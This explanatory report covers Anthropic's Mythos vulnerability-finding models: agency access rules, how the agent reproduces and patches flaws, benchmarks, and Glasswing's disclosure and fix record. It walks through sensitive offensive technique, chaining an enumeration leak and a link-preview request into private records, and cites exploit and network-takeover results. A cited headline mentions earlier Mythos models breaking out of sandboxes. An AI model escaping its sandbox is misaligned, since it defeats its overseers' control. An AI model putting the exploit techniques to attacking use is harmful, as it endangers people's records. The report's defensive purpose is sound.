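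The remaining reason concerned the applicant's customers. Anthropic said the risk of someone passing on or repurposing the capabilities was higher when an organisation mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it took "a more cautious approach" in those cases.

This wording seems to describe suppliers more than agencies. It would hardly affect a benefits office but could affect a company that writes software for police forces. It is unclear how Anthropic would apply it to a police force itself. The caution was not a complete ban, since Booz Allen, which does much of its work for defence and intelligence agencies, had already used a Mythos model through Project Glasswing.

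By 2 December, Anthropic had removed the whole list from the help page. It may have changed its policy or only shortened the page, which it had also reorganised in other ways. A military supplier therefore can't assume that Anthropic now treats it like any other applicant. The offer to customers with ITAR work suggests some willingness to serve the defence industry, but ITAR also covers civilian space companies.

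An agency that Anthropic turns down can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days. Anthropic advises reapplying if something has changed or the agency has stronger evidence. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw an approved agency's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Contractors who work for agencies

Many agencies pay a company to run some or all of their security. By default, that company's CVP approval covers only internal use, meaning security work on its own code, products and infrastructure. To use Mythos on an agency's systems, the company needs a second approval for external use, which it can apply for only after Anthropic has approved its internal use.

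The usual route is a managed service, in which a contractor's staff operate the model, review its output and give the agency a finished result, such as a report or corrected code. The agency's staff never give the model instructions or see its raw output. To get approval, the contractor must explain how the service works, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week and requires a separate approval for each service.

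A contractor may prefer to sell a product, such as a scanner that an agency runs itself. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products. By December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, provided that data retention is on, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. A company that serves customers without approval breaks the CVP's terms and can lose its place in the programme.

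Some common government arrangements don't clearly fit these categories. A state's central IT department may protect the benefits agency's systems as well as its own, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the benefits agency counts as a customer. It's also unclear whether a contractor's employee who sits in the agency's office and uses its account is doing internal work. The agency should get an answer in writing, since the penalty could affect its own access.

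Contractors also appear to have no way to run a managed service with Mythos through Bedrock until EFS arrives or Bedrock supports the required human review. Anthropic allows ZDR in the CVP only for internal use, but for now it admits Bedrock customers to the CVP only if they have a ZDR exemption. Unless GovCloud has different terms, an agency that wants to use Mythos there soon may have to apply in its own name and have its own employees run the model.

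## How does Mythos find and fix a hidden vulnerability, and how well?

An approved team runs Mythos 5.2 as an agent, using a program such as Claude Code that lets the model open files, run commands and choose its next step from the results. In a defensive review, the agent reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, tries to trigger it on a test copy, rates it, drafts a patch and tests the patch. Staff set the limits at the start and make the decisions that require knowledge of the agency. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says the first Mythos model needs less manual guidance than earlier models to understand a large codebase and show that a flaw in it is exploitable.

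### From a suspicion to a tested patch

Suppose the benefits office wants its claimants' website reviewed and doesn't yet know about the missing access check. Staff first choose which repositories the agent may read. They build a test copy of the site with invented claimants, because testing the live site might open a real person's file or interrupt payments.

The agent can rarely read an entire codebase. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) collected 920 known flaws from 139 open-source projects, and the median codebase had 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading that much once with Mythos 5.2 would cost about $49. The agent therefore searches for the parts that handle logins, payments and personal records, and follows a request from the web page to the database. On the benefits site, it might notice that the letters page checks the claimant's number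 against the logged-in user, but the payments page does not.

This difference suggests that a claimant who changes the number in the address might be able to read someone else's payment record. That could be wrong, because another program might make the check before the request reaches the site, and its code might be in a repository that the agent can't read. An engineer who knows the system can save a lot of time by explaining what handles requests first.

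To find out, the agent logs in to the test copy as one invented claimant and requests another's payments. If the second claimant's record appears, the flaw is real. If not, the agent examines the response, revises the hypothesis and tries again. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, let agents work in the same way, using the output of each attempt to improve the next. The paper cites research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, so automating this step could save a small team a good deal of time.

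Reproducing a flaw removes many false alarms, but a person still has to check that the test copy behaves like the live system. Anthropic's staff review its models' reports before sending them to open-source maintainers, but by October they had reviewed only about a fifth of the candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects can now also sign up to receive reports faster, without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Anthropic built that service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An agency with a backlog would probably do better to review fewer reports properly.

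Ranking the confirmed flaws requires even more knowledge of the agency. The code for an internal report page, for example, may look the same whether the page is open to the whole internet or only to three clerks. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, severity depends on how an organisation has set up the software, which permissions separate its users and what an attacker would need beforehand. Source code often doesn't show these things. Of 27 findings that the article examined, 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. A team that followed the model's ranking would have started with some of the wrong repairs. The agent can explain what a flaw exposes, but someone who knows the service should decide what to fix first.

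The agent might draft a patch of only a few lines for the missing access check. The median official fix in CyberGym-E2E changed seven lines in one file, although the largest changed 3,988 lines. An engineer still has to decide where the fix belongs. Adding the check to the payments page would fix this vulnerability, while adding it to code that every page shares would also protect pages nobody has reviewed. However, a mistake in the shared code could break the whole site.

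The agent then repeats the original test on the patched copy, where it should now fail, and runs the site's existing tests. The team needs both results because a patch that disabled the payments page would stop the attack but also stop claimants from seeing their payments, while one that only hid the number from the address bar might leave the page working and the vulnerability open.

Existing tests can also miss a legitimate use. A strict check might lock out a daughter who manages her father's claim, and if nobody has written a test for representatives, the agent may report that everything works. This could be common. When Shi and colleagues prepared their benchmark, experts rejected 26% of the cases that reached the last stage of checking, because tests failed or didn't cover the vulnerable code well enough. Staff need to consider who uses the page before they approve the patch and install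 it on the live site.

### What older scanners miss

Many agencies already use scanners that compare code with a list of known mistakes, such as a password written into a file or a library version with a published flaw. These scanners are fast and cheap, and they give the same result each time they check the same code. They are poor at finding the benefits office's flaw because it is a missing line in the payments page rather than a suspicious one, and the scanners have no rule that a payment record belongs to one claimant.

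Another established method, fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects since 2016, according to Wang and colleagues. But fuzzing can be slow. They cite a median of 324 days for it to reveal a flaw in those projects. It also wouldn't detect the benefits office's flaw, since the website displays the wrong person's record without crashing.

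Mythos can work out the missing rule from other evidence, such as the check on the letters page. But it can also infer a rule that the agency never intended, and two runs on the same code may produce different findings. It makes sense to keep running the older scanner on every code change and use Mythos for flaws that depend on what the software is supposed to do.

### How three minor weaknesses can expose records

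Exploit chains are harder to find because the evidence is spread across several systems. For example, three teams might each run one part of a benefits system and each find a weakness in its own part.

| Service | Weakness | Why its team rates it minor |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booking | Any visitor can learn whether a claim number exists | A claim number does not open a file by itself |
| Job-search diary | The server opens any link a claimant enters and displays a preview | The diary server holds no private records |
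| Records store | Any agency server with a valid claim number can get the file | Outsiders cannot reach the store |

An attacker could learn valid claim numbers from the booking service, then use the diary's preview to make an agency server request the matching files. The diary would then show the attacker private records from a store they could not reach directly.

The records team assumed that outsiders couldn't get in, but they could through the diary. The diary team looked for private data on its own server and didn't consider what that server could reach.

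A reviewer who checks one service at a time will probably accept the same assumptions. Even reading the code of all three services may not be enough, because network settings determine whether the diary server can contact the records store. The agency would also have to give Mythos those settings, and preferably a test copy in which the three services run together. The agent could then look for routes from something an outsider controls to something the agency wants to protect, and test any complete route with invented records.

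People miss chains partly because there are so many combinations to check. Thirty services have 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Most have no dangerous connection, but a human team can't examine them all closely. Doing so would take a model a lot of compute, so staff should tell it which records and functions matter most.

Any one repair would break this chain, but the records store should probably come first, because an attacker who found another way into the network could get the same files. Someone also needs the authority to raise that repair's priority, since the records team still lists the weakness as minor.

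Some outside evidence from simulated attacks, rather than code reviews, suggests that Mythos models can link many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated network. In its best attempts, the model took over the whole network, The Decoder reports. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute is now building harder simulations with active defences. An agency can't use these results to predict a success rate on its own code, but they make the claim about chains more believable.

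### What CyberGym measures

Anthropic says that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

The main CyberGym task mostly measures how well an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability rather than find a hidden one. The agent receives the code from before a historical flaw was fixed, plus a description of the flaw that includes its type, cause and approximate location. It must then produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched version.

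The full benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. Wang and colleagues also defined a harder version without the description, and two easier ones. In the easiest, the agent also sees the official patch, much as an attacker might study a new fix to attack systems that haven't installed it.

In 2025 tests on a sample of 300 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% when it could reason at length before answering. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reproduced 83.1% of all 1,507 flaws with one attempt at each, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which took the figure from Anthropic's system card (the safety and performance report that accompanies a model). The scores may not be exactly comparable because the earlier tests used only a sample, but the difference is far too large for sampling to explain.

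That progress is useful to an agency because public vulnerability notices often describe a flaw without including a working test. A team then has to build one before it can tell whether its own system is affected. A model that can usually build the test from the written notice saves the team that work.

CyberGym covers only memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, mostly in C and C++ software. These flaws account for over 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that Wang and colleagues cite. But the missing access check on the claimants' website isn't a memory-safety flaw, and neither is any link in the invented chain, so a high CyberGym score is only indirect evidence that a model would find either.

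Small differences between high scores are not very informative. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than better security work. It recommends tests that require the model to find an unknown flaw, judge whether an attacker can reach it, reproduce it and repair it, and that also count false alarms.

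CyberGym-E2E tests much of that sequence. The agent must find a flaw, reproduce it and write a patch, and the developers' own tests then check that the program still works. Shi and colleagues found that the agents they tested patched flaws at a high rate but struggled to find and reproduce them. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has a similar test called CyberBench, which also gives the agent no description of the flaw.

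### How Mythos 5.2 compares with the other models

Anthropic's own test, CVE Rediscovery, provides the most direct comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Models searched for 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

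Mythos missed roughly 190 flaws and Opus missed about 340, a gap of about eight percentage points. For an agency that needs to find nearly everything, the number of misses is a more useful comparison than the percentage-point gap.

The test has some limits. Anthropic disabled Opus's safeguards for it, so Opus could do worse for a verified team if safeguards still block some of the team's requests. The models might also have seen reports of published flaws during training. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of this in CyberGym, but they tested older models on different tasks. A rediscovery rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model that found 90% of the flaws could still waste a lot of staff time.

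Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides some evidence from unfamiliar flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that the Mythos 5.2 scanning campaign roughly doubled the discovery results of the Mythos 5.1 campaign. He added that earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, which makes the increase more impressive. But Mozilla had worked closely with Anthropic all year, and the two campaigns were not a controlled comparison.

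Pogorelec also reports a result that Anthropic attributes to an unnamed security firm. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, one in six had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested, so each of the rest had been found by at least one of those models. It is unclear whether the models tested included Opus 5.5.

| Task | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier Mythos models | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
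| Find published flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | 89.6% | None known | 81.3%, safeguards disabled | None known |
| Find new flaws in Firefox | About double Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 is the baseline | None known | None known |
| Reproduce a described flaw (CyberGym) | None known | Preview: 83.1% | None known | None known |
| Turn a known Firefox flaw into a working exploit | None known | Preview: 72.4% of trials | None known | None known |
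| Fix a flaw and keep the program working | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The Firefox exploit test used 50 known flaws in the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each and produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials. Help Net Security calls the improvement real but narrower than it sounds. The model started each trial with a known crash, so the test measured its ability to exploit flaws rather than find them.

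Outside analysts also saw Mythos's clearest advantage in exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code. Some early comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't show this advantage because both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests that are harder to max out, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference.

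Later Mythos models kept that lead over Opus, at least until the 5.5 generation. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic says the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across internal cyber tests. It also says the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the tests in the card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general model without specific training for cyber tasks, which may partly explain the gap. It is unknown how much of the gap in exploitation Opus 5.5 has closed.

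The evidence on repairs is much weaker. No known score supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 fixes flaws better than its predecessors. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, on fixing vulnerabilities in real code. The model passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases and the security tests in only 19.0%, so many of its patches left the program working but insecure.

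That result isn't a repair rate for Mythos 5.2, which is two versions newer, and Fable 5's public safeguards may have lowered its score. The result also conflicts with the high patching rate in CyberGym-E2E, probably because the tasks differ. An agent in CyberGym-E2E receives a crash report before it starts the patch, and stopping a particular crash may be easier than enforcing a missing rule. Fixing the benefits office's access check will probably be more like enforcing a missing rule.

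People write incomplete patches too. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on CyberGym, some of the agents' inputs still crashed programs after the official patch, which revealed that at least 17 past patches were incomplete. A team should therefore test any patch against several variations of the attack, whoever wrote it.

### When does a team need Mythos?

In October 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet, but on 30 November it called Mythos its most advanced cybersecurity model, which can confuse a buyer. Mythos 5.2 came out between the two statements, which may explain the difference. It is less clear whether Opus 5.5 had overtaken Mythos 5.1 or whether Anthropic was comparing it only with other Opus models. For a buyer choosing between the current models, the CVE Rediscovery scores favour Mythos 5.2.

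Some reviews may not need Mythos. Opus 5.5 rediscovered more than four-fifths of the flaws in the test. The findings from a first Opus scan could easily keep a small team busy for months, so the team could wait to use Mythos until it had dealt with the worst ones.

Older public models have also done well when someone knew where to look. In April 2026, Vidoc Security tried to reproduce findings that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced flaws in the operating system FreeBSD and the cryptography library Botan. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the one in OpenBSD, another operating system, and both models got only partial results on two other projects. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. Vidoc knew these projects contained flaws worth finding, which made the task easier than searching unfamiliar code. An agency has the same advantage when it receives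 a specific warning about software it uses.

Opus 5.5 is therefore a sensible default for running a first scan, checking a reported flaw and drafting a routine patch. Sonnet 5.5 may be good enough for simpler work, such as sorting alerts or explaining a short piece of code, but no comparable score supports using it for a full search.

Mythos is easier to justify for a payment system or an emergency service, where one missed flaw could do great harm. It also makes sense for searching across many connected systems, investigating a possible flaw that Opus flagged but couldn't reproduce, and searching again after the team has repaired what Opus found. The case for using Mythos on chains is based on the simulated attacks and the Mythos line's record in exploitation, because no known score compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on chains.

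A team outside the CVP can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security if it is a Claude Enterprise customer. Claude Security scans code, monitors repositories for changes and tracks whether findings have been fixed. It might suit an agency whose code doesn't have to stay in GovCloud. The team could also use Fable 5.2, which blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. If it used Fable 5.2 to look for suspicious code, it might still have to prove the flaw another way.

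An agency can also run its own comparison of Mythos and Opus before it commits much money. It could take an old version of its software with several flaws that have since been fixed, and give each model the same budget to find them. Staff would count the real flaws, the false alarms and the hours they spent checking both. The budgets should be equal because Opus is cheaper and can make more passes over the code for the same money, and several passes with Opus might find flaws that one pass with Mythos misses.

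## What did earlier users find, and how much of it was fixed?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could search it for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 more organisations, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the programme already had participants from more than a dozen countries.

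Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reported what they found to each project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Press coverage often mixes the partners' results with Anthropic's own, which are a separate set of data. The 129,000 vulnerabilities in the GovCloud announcement come from the partners, who have published few details. Nearly all the public evidence about repairs comes from Anthropic's open-source work.

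### The count of 129,000

Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic took this total, which covers April to July 2026, from a survey of some of the partners. Neither Todd nor the announcement gives the number of partners included, so outsiders can't work out what share of the roughly 200 the figure covers.

If all 200 had contributed, the average would be about 645 vulnerabilities each. Fewer did, so the average among contributors must be higher. A few very large software companies may account for much of the total, so the average is a poor estimate of what a state agency would find.

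凤凰网 reports that "verified" means only that each partner checked its own findings, without an independent audit. One partner might have required a working exploit before counting a flaw, while another accepted an engineer's reading of the code. Two partners that use the same library could also have each counted the same flaw. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) described the flaws as verified by Project Glasswing, which could give the impression of a central check.

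More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities, about a quarter, were rated critical or high severity. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched, so the survey can't provide a repair rate. An average of the answers Anthropic received might be too high, because partners that had fixed most of their flaws had more reason to answer.

The survey is reasonable evidence that Mythos models helped large organisations find many flaws that their own staff considered real, but not that those organisations became much safer, since that depends on what they did about the flaws.

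### One analyst and 138 repositories

The GovCloud announcement includes only one individual result, a review by Booz Allen. Anthropic reports that one Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in live use, across 138 repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen says the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

That is more than eleven repositories a day. An analyst working eight hours on each of the twelve days would have had about 42 minutes per repository, so the model must have done most of the reading. The saving is plausible, but Booz Allen estimated it itself and doesn't appear to have had a second team review the same code without Mythos.

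The announcement doesn't say how many flaws the analyst found, how serious they were or how many Booz Allen fixed. It also doesn't say how long the engineers responsible for the eight systems spent confirming the results. The review was fast, but if the analyst gave those engineers 200 findings on the twelfth day, they still had to confirm each one.

Anthropic has also published an article about how Comcast, the American cable company, uses Mythos. The GovCloud announcement links to it but gives no result for Comcast.

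### What happened to Anthropic's own findings

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms help to check them by trying to reproduce each flaw, judging how serious it is and writing a report for the maintainer. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as real.

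Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. A firm had first checked 1,862 of these, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, warning that they may include false alarms. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and released fixes for 629.

The firms had therefore confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported. Some may be duplicates, but Anthropic says it and the firms are holding back many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity to report them.

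The dashboard also has a ledger of 7,349 entries. For each one, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the finding's details, but keeps the details secret until the maintainer has had time to act. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details.

The best-known criticism of these results is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, which the company VulnCheck published on 9 November 2026. In it, the researcher Patrick Garrity called the project's record "a staggering failure". He counted 7,349 findings as public and only 217 as fixed. Calling these findings public is generous to Anthropic, since many of the entries show little more than a hash, a date, a status and a severity rating.

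Garrity's count of 217 is lower than the dashboard's 629 because he counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found Garrity's numbers accurate but his choice of total unfavourable to Anthropic.

The fix rate depends heavily on which numbers one divides.

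| Compared with | Number | If 217 are fixed | If 629 are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The 0.6% rate caused most of the bad publicity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put it at less than 0.5%, which is slightly too low. The rate is a fair measure of how far Anthropic still has to go, but it is a poor guide to whether maintainers fix the flaws they receive, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Nobody has yet checked whether most of the candidates are real.

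The 12.4% rate is better for that purpose. It means about one report in eight had led to a released fix. The share of genuine flaws fixed is probably higher, because the 5,087 reports include some false alarms and many that maintainers had only just received.

### Is the gap getting wider?

Garrity also wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes. But the 12,000 are new candidates on the dashboard, while the 15 fixes come from the ledger, which grew by only 4,613 entries. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 reported in Garrity's earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), to 629 in November.

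Garrity took the September mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger as a sign that Anthropic hadn't reviewed the ledger properly. This may be right, and Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment. But an incomplete ledger would be weak evidence that repairs have almost stopped.

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) copied the earlier totals for 22 May.

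| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reports to maintainers | Patched | Share of reports patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The September number of reports is an estimate, the sum of the 2,096 ledger entries marked "disclosed" and the 202 marked "fixed". The same sum for November is 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total, so the September estimate is probably close.

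Maintainers released more patches per week in the autumn than in the summer, but the share of reports with a patch fell because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports. Over the eight weeks to 2 November, Anthropic's totals rose by an average of roughly 1,500 candidates, 350 reports and 26 patches a week. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so these are only averages, but the differences between them are too large to be explained by the timing of the updates.

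### What the open-source record leaves out

The dashboard covers only open-source projects. Cornelißen points out that it doesn't show the fixes Glasswing partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make when they find flaws in their own software. So neither 0.6% nor 12.4% is the partners' repair rate.

The partners' fix rate could be much higher, because a company that owns its code can assign an engineer to a flaw, while Anthropic has to persuade someone it doesn't employ to spend time on it. The partners could settle the question by publishing their totals, but most of those surveyed didn't give one even to Anthropic. Garrity's conclusion about Glasswing as a whole goes further than his data, and any claim that the partners have fixed most of their flaws would also go beyond the evidence.

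Garrity's other main figure has a similar limit. He found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. A CVE normally describes a flaw in software that other people run. If the benefits office found and fixed the missing access check on its own website, the CVE catalogue would probably not include it.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement for its products, which Cornelißen mentions as a reason for the article's sharp tone. Anthropic has a larger interest in the opposite conclusion. Both companies use the same public totals, so readers can check the arithmetic without trusting either.

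Like a Glasswing partner, an agency owns some of its code and pays people to maintain it. But it may have no more time for unexpected security work than a volunteer open-source maintainer does, and the open-source record is the best public evidence of what can go wrong when maintainers lack that time.

### Real flaws, weak flaws and false alarms

Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, which is the share of the 6,376 reviewed candidates that the outside firms confirmed as real. The rate doesn't cover the other 31,590 candidates.

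The rate also counts flaws that someone else has already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix because an attacker can't normally reach the code. This resolves part of the contradiction Garrity saw between the high rate and the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

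Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. In May, he received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, Stenberg needed hours to check them.

By 6 November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 of the 34 that curl had published weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting assessment. The project had rejected 56% of the published reports, or 76% of those it had finished assessing.

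Curl is one of 680 projects, so it can't show how often Anthropic is wrong overall. It may also be unusually difficult, because people have searched its code for many years. But its figures are closer to what an agency cares about, because Stenberg decides whether a finding is a vulnerability in curl as people use it. An outside firm may confirm that code misbehaves without knowing whether that makes it vulnerable in actual use.

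Claude and maintainers also disagreed about severity. Garrity found in September that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, which partly explains Claude's high percentage but not why maintainers gave the same findings lower ratings.

The ledger contains serious flaws, including some that resemble the benefits office's. Claude models found a way to become an administrator of the chat system Rocket.Chat without logging in, and a flaw in the code-hosting system Gitea that exposed one repository's data to users of another. They also found a way around a check in the social network software Mastodon that limits which addresses the server may contact. An attacker could use a flaw like that to reach a private system through a public one, as happened with the job-search diary's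 preview in the earlier example.

By November, VulnCheck knew of only two of the 442 credited flaws that attackers had exploited, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, Todd reports. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that any AI had discovered, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

This makes the more alarming early claims about Mythos look overstated, but it doesn't make the flaws harmless. Anthropic keeps the details of many of them secret, and a maintainer may release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Attackers also have plenty of older flaws to choose from. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws by reachability, cost, access and value. A flaw in a page that handles benefit payments would probably be valuable to them.

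### Why people are now the slow part

Anthropic can search many projects at once by running more copies of a model. But someone who knows the software has to check each finding, including whether anyone has already reported it, and few people know any one project well enough to do that.

Fixing the flaw requires the same people again. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not yet be widely installed, so a flaw in a library that the benefits office uses could be counted among the 629 patched ones while the office still runs the old version.

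Delay also wastes work, because it makes it more likely that someone else will find and fix the same flaw, and recognising each duplicate takes time. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. The number of duplicates in Garrity's comparison rose from two in September to 1,670 in November.

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, its main response for open-source software. The opt-in service provides faster, unreviewed reports, and projects that join get free, periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. By the launch, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every report, according to Poireault.

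That total is higher than the 3,225 direct reports on the November dashboard. Duplicates may explain the difference, since adding the ledger's 1,654 duplicates to the dashboard figure gives 4,879, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

OSS Scanner gets information to maintainers sooner, which helps projects that have time to use it. It doesn't reduce the total amount of checking and may increase it, because maintainers now have to find the false alarms that a security firm would have removed. According to Cornelißen, curl has had so many reports from all sources that since 26 October it has accepted low- and medium-severity ones only as public issues, instead of handling them privately first.

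In contrast, Cornelißen's own, much smaller project uses AI to search open-source software but has someone check each finding and attach reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison and may have chosen responsive projects, so checking findings first probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Anthropic's 12.4%. Still, the result suggests that maintainers will act on most reports if they arrive in manageable numbers with good evidence.

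In August, Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security, The Next Web (2026) reported. The grants can support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, or redesigning software to prevent a whole class of attack. Credits help pay for model use but not for maintainers' time, so they seem better suited to drafting patches than to reviewing them.

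The Anthropic Cyber Mission also covers defenders of critical infrastructure. In the week of its October launch, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic had enlisted 11 firms to work on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. These specialist firms could supply some of the people a small water utility lacks, but no public results yet show whether they have shortened anyone's backlog.

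### What an agency should plan for

Evidence from open-source projects supports Anthropic's advice to add people to check and fix findings, and a rough calculation shows why this matters more than faster scanning.

Suppose two engineers at the benefits office can each spend two days a week on findings from Mythos. It takes them half a day to check a finding, and two days to repair a real flaw, test the patch and get it approved. A full scan returns 100 findings, half of them real.

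Checking all 100 takes 50 working days, and repairing the 50 real flaws takes another 100 days. The engineers have four days a week between them, so they need about 37 weeks. If Mythos did the scan in an hour instead of a week, the office would finish one week sooner. Adding a third engineer for two days a week would save about 12 weeks.

The office could also start by scanning only the payments service. If that scan produced 20 findings, half of them real, the two engineers would finish in under eight weeks and could then scan the next service. Some flaws would stay undiscovered for longer, but the engineers would fix the payments flaws first and wouldn't have to store a long list of ways to attack the agency.

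This assumes that the office can tell in advance which services matter most. In Todd's article, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, similarly distinguishes a flaw in an exposed critical system from one behind effective isolation. The office's engineers can usually make that judgement before they run the model.

Old systems make each repair slower. Anthropic gives the example of a ministry in Alberta, Canada, that maintains roughly 1,280 applications and 3,400 repositories for all 27 of the province's ministries. Most of these had never had a systematic security review. The ministry used Claude to assess 466 million lines of code in 20 hours.

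Reading that much code once with Mythos 5.2 would cost about $37,000 at the list price, assuming ten tokens a line. That is far less than the ministry's backlog of insecure code, unaddressed bugs and outdated software, which runs into billions of dollars. A US state with similar systems could probably afford the search, but it might have nobody left who understands the oldest programs and no tests to show whether a patch has broken them.

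Official deadlines are only of limited help in deciding which flaws to fix first. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. The default for recent flaws was two weeks. The order covered only flaws that had a CVE identifier and that attackers had already used, and it didn't bind the states.

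The missing access check on the claimants' website would meet neither condition, so the office would have to set its own deadline. Two weeks would be ambitious by general standards. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, citing research by the credit rating company Moody's.

When a repair will take months, the office can reduce the danger in the meantime by taking the affected page offline, limiting how many claim numbers one visitor can open, or blocking the diary server from contacting the records store. These measures don't fix the problem and may inconvenience claimants, but an engineer can often put them in place the day someone confirms the flaw.

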